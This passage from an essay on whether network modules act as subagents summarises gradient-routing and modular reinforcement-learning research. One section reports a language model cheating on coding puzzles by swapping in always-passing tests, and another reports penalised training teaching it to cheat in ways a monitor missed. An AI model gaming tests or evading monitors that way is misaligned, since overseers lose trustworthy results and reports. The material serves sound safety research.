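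They separated the two behaviours with gradient routing, which controls which weights can learn from which examples. In some episodes, a label showed which square the agent had reached. If it was the diamond, they updated only one of the experts, and if it was the ghost, they updated only the other. They also trained the gate to favour the matching expert. Episodes without labels updated both experts as usual.

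After training, the researchers set the gate so that only the diamond expert ran. The agent then headed for diamonds, even where no label would have been available. With labels on 5 percent of the squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with labels on six times as many squares. Both parts of the method were necessary. Without the blocked updates, the experts did not specialize reliably. With the gate fixed at an equal mix, they began to specialize but on average lost that specialization later.

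The diamond expert almost never headed for the ghost alone, but it walked onto the ghost when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond, which ended the episode before it could reach the diamond. This counts against the expert having an aim of its own, although it seems to have one, because an expert that pursued diamonds by whatever means worked would have gone around the ghost.

The expert never learned the detour because walking onto a ghost earned a full reward during training. The researchers had separated two patterns of movement that served the same reward.

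A network without separate experts also learned behaviour that could suggest two motives. The researchers penalised it for reaching a ghost only when a label was available, and showed it in advance which squares had labels. It learned to avoid labelled ghosts and walk to nearby unlabelled ones. A single network trained on one reward can therefore behave quite differently depending on whether a label is available.

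*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code and return the test that checked its code, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed. A monitor caught this trick but missed two others. Answers the monitor flagged updated only a removable adapter. Other answers also updated a second adapter, which stayed in the model.

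With both adapters running, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of its answers. Removing the first adapter cut cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate on the puzzles was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without the special updates, removing the same adapter left cheating at about 22 percent. A different approach, penalising flagged answers, taught the model to cheat in about 26 percent of its answers by a method the monitor couldn't detect.

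This is good evidence that developers can concentrate a disposition in chosen weights and remove it while keeping a related skill. The adapter still doesn't look like a subagent. It was trained on the same reward as the rest of the model, and in this experiment the cheating relied on one trick and didn't spread to the methods the monitor missed. Both adapters also ran for every token during training on the puzzles, so no router had to select the cheating adapter.

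### One reward per module

Separate rewards change what each part of a system learns to pursue. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built an agent with four needs, comparable to hunger and thirst. Each need had a target level of 5, and its actual level fell steadily. The resources that raised the levels were concentrated in the four corners of a grid, so the agent could not satisfy every need in one place.

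The agent had a separate network, or module, for each need. A module's reward at each step was the reduction in the squared gap between its level and the target:

$$r_i = (5-h_{i,t})^2 - (5-h_{i,t+1})^2$$

Raising a level from 1 to 2 earned $16-9=7$, while raising it from 4 to 5 earned only 1. Each module learned to estimate a value $Q_i(a)$ for every move $a$, meaning the future reward it could expect for its own need. The agent then usually made the move with the highest total:

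$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(a)$$

An emptier need usually had more reward to gain, so its module tended to have more influence on the total.

The researchers compared this agent with a single network of the same size that received one combined reward. The single network needed a carefully chosen period of random exploration, but the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. When one module moved the agent towards its own resource, the others learned about squares they would not have chosen. Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed one level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The single network lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable.

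*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the comparison to more environments. It reports that modular agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the modules as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action.

### The corridor with separate rewards

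The corridor shows why separate rewards matter so much. Suppose the agent is in square 3, two steps from square 1 and five from square 8. A reward loses half its value for every step after the first, and both parts are trained in every square and with the food at either end. The table gives the value of each first move, assuming the part then makes the best moves for its own reward.

| Reward | Part | Food west: move west / east | Food east: move west / east |
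|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Expert A or B | 0.50 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.13 |
| Food only | Food module | 0.50 / 0.13 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Water only | Water module | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.50 / 0.13 |

With a shared reward, both experts favour whichever resource is nearer. With separate rewards, the modules disagree in both layouts. When the food moves to the other end, the food module changes direction to pursue the same goal, whereas a module that had learned only to go west would keep going west.

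The five tests for a subagent give different results for an ordinary expert, Cloud and colleagues' diamond expert, and a module with its own reward.

| Test | Ordinary expert | Diamond expert | Module with its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim distinct from the whole's | No evidence | Partly, since it favours diamonds although both squares paid the same | Yes |
| Different means in different contexts | No evidence | Finds paths to diamonds but does not avoid a ghost on the way | Yes, when the resource moves |
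| Keeps or recovers information | Only from the hidden state | Sees the whole grid at every step | Sees the level of its need at every step |
| Affects which behaviour wins | Often | Yes, if the gate gives it weight | Yes, through the total |
| Removal ends the aim and not only a skill | Not shown | Turning off the ghost expert largely ended trips to the ghost, and the agent could still navigate | Expected, since the other modules can still move the agent |

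A module with its own reward is the strongest candidate for a subagent. Dulberg and colleagues did not remove a module, so the last entry is a prediction based on the design. The module's aim is also very simple, and it needs no private memory because its current level of need shows how much it still has to do.

### Who decides between the parts

Even a module with its own goal doesn't control the agent alone. In the corridor with the food to the west, the total is about 0.52 for moving west and 0.19 for moving east, so the agent moves west. If the agent becomes very thirsty and the reward for water grows tenfold, the totals become 0.66 and 0.75. The agent now moves east, although the food module still assigns a higher value to moving west.

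The rule that adds the values treats food and water alike, but whoever sets the size of the rewards largely decides which module has the most influence on the agent's behavior. In Cloud and colleagues' agent, the gate largely determines this, and the researchers could override it by fixing its value.

Some designs let each part influence its own weight. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent with four controllers, named stabilize, avoid, approach and explore. Each controller proposes a movement and gives it a priority, and an arbiter turns the priorities into weights with a softmax function. A command centre holds the memory and sends signals to all four controllers, and the whole system trains on one total loss.

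Separate rewards would make such an arrangement unstable. Suppose two controllers start with a priority of 0, so each has a weight of 0.5. If one raises its priority to 3, its weight rises to 0.95. A controller with its own reward would learn to do this whenever more control earned it more reward, and the other would learn to do the same. With a shared loss, a controller doesn't benefit from setting its priority too high, because taking control from a better proposal increases the loss for both.

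A language model's experts cannot make such a bid during a conversation, because a router with fixed weights scores them before any of them runs. If developers kept an ordinary router but gave the experts separate rewards, the experts might develop conflicting goals. The router and the layers below it would still determine which experts could process each token.
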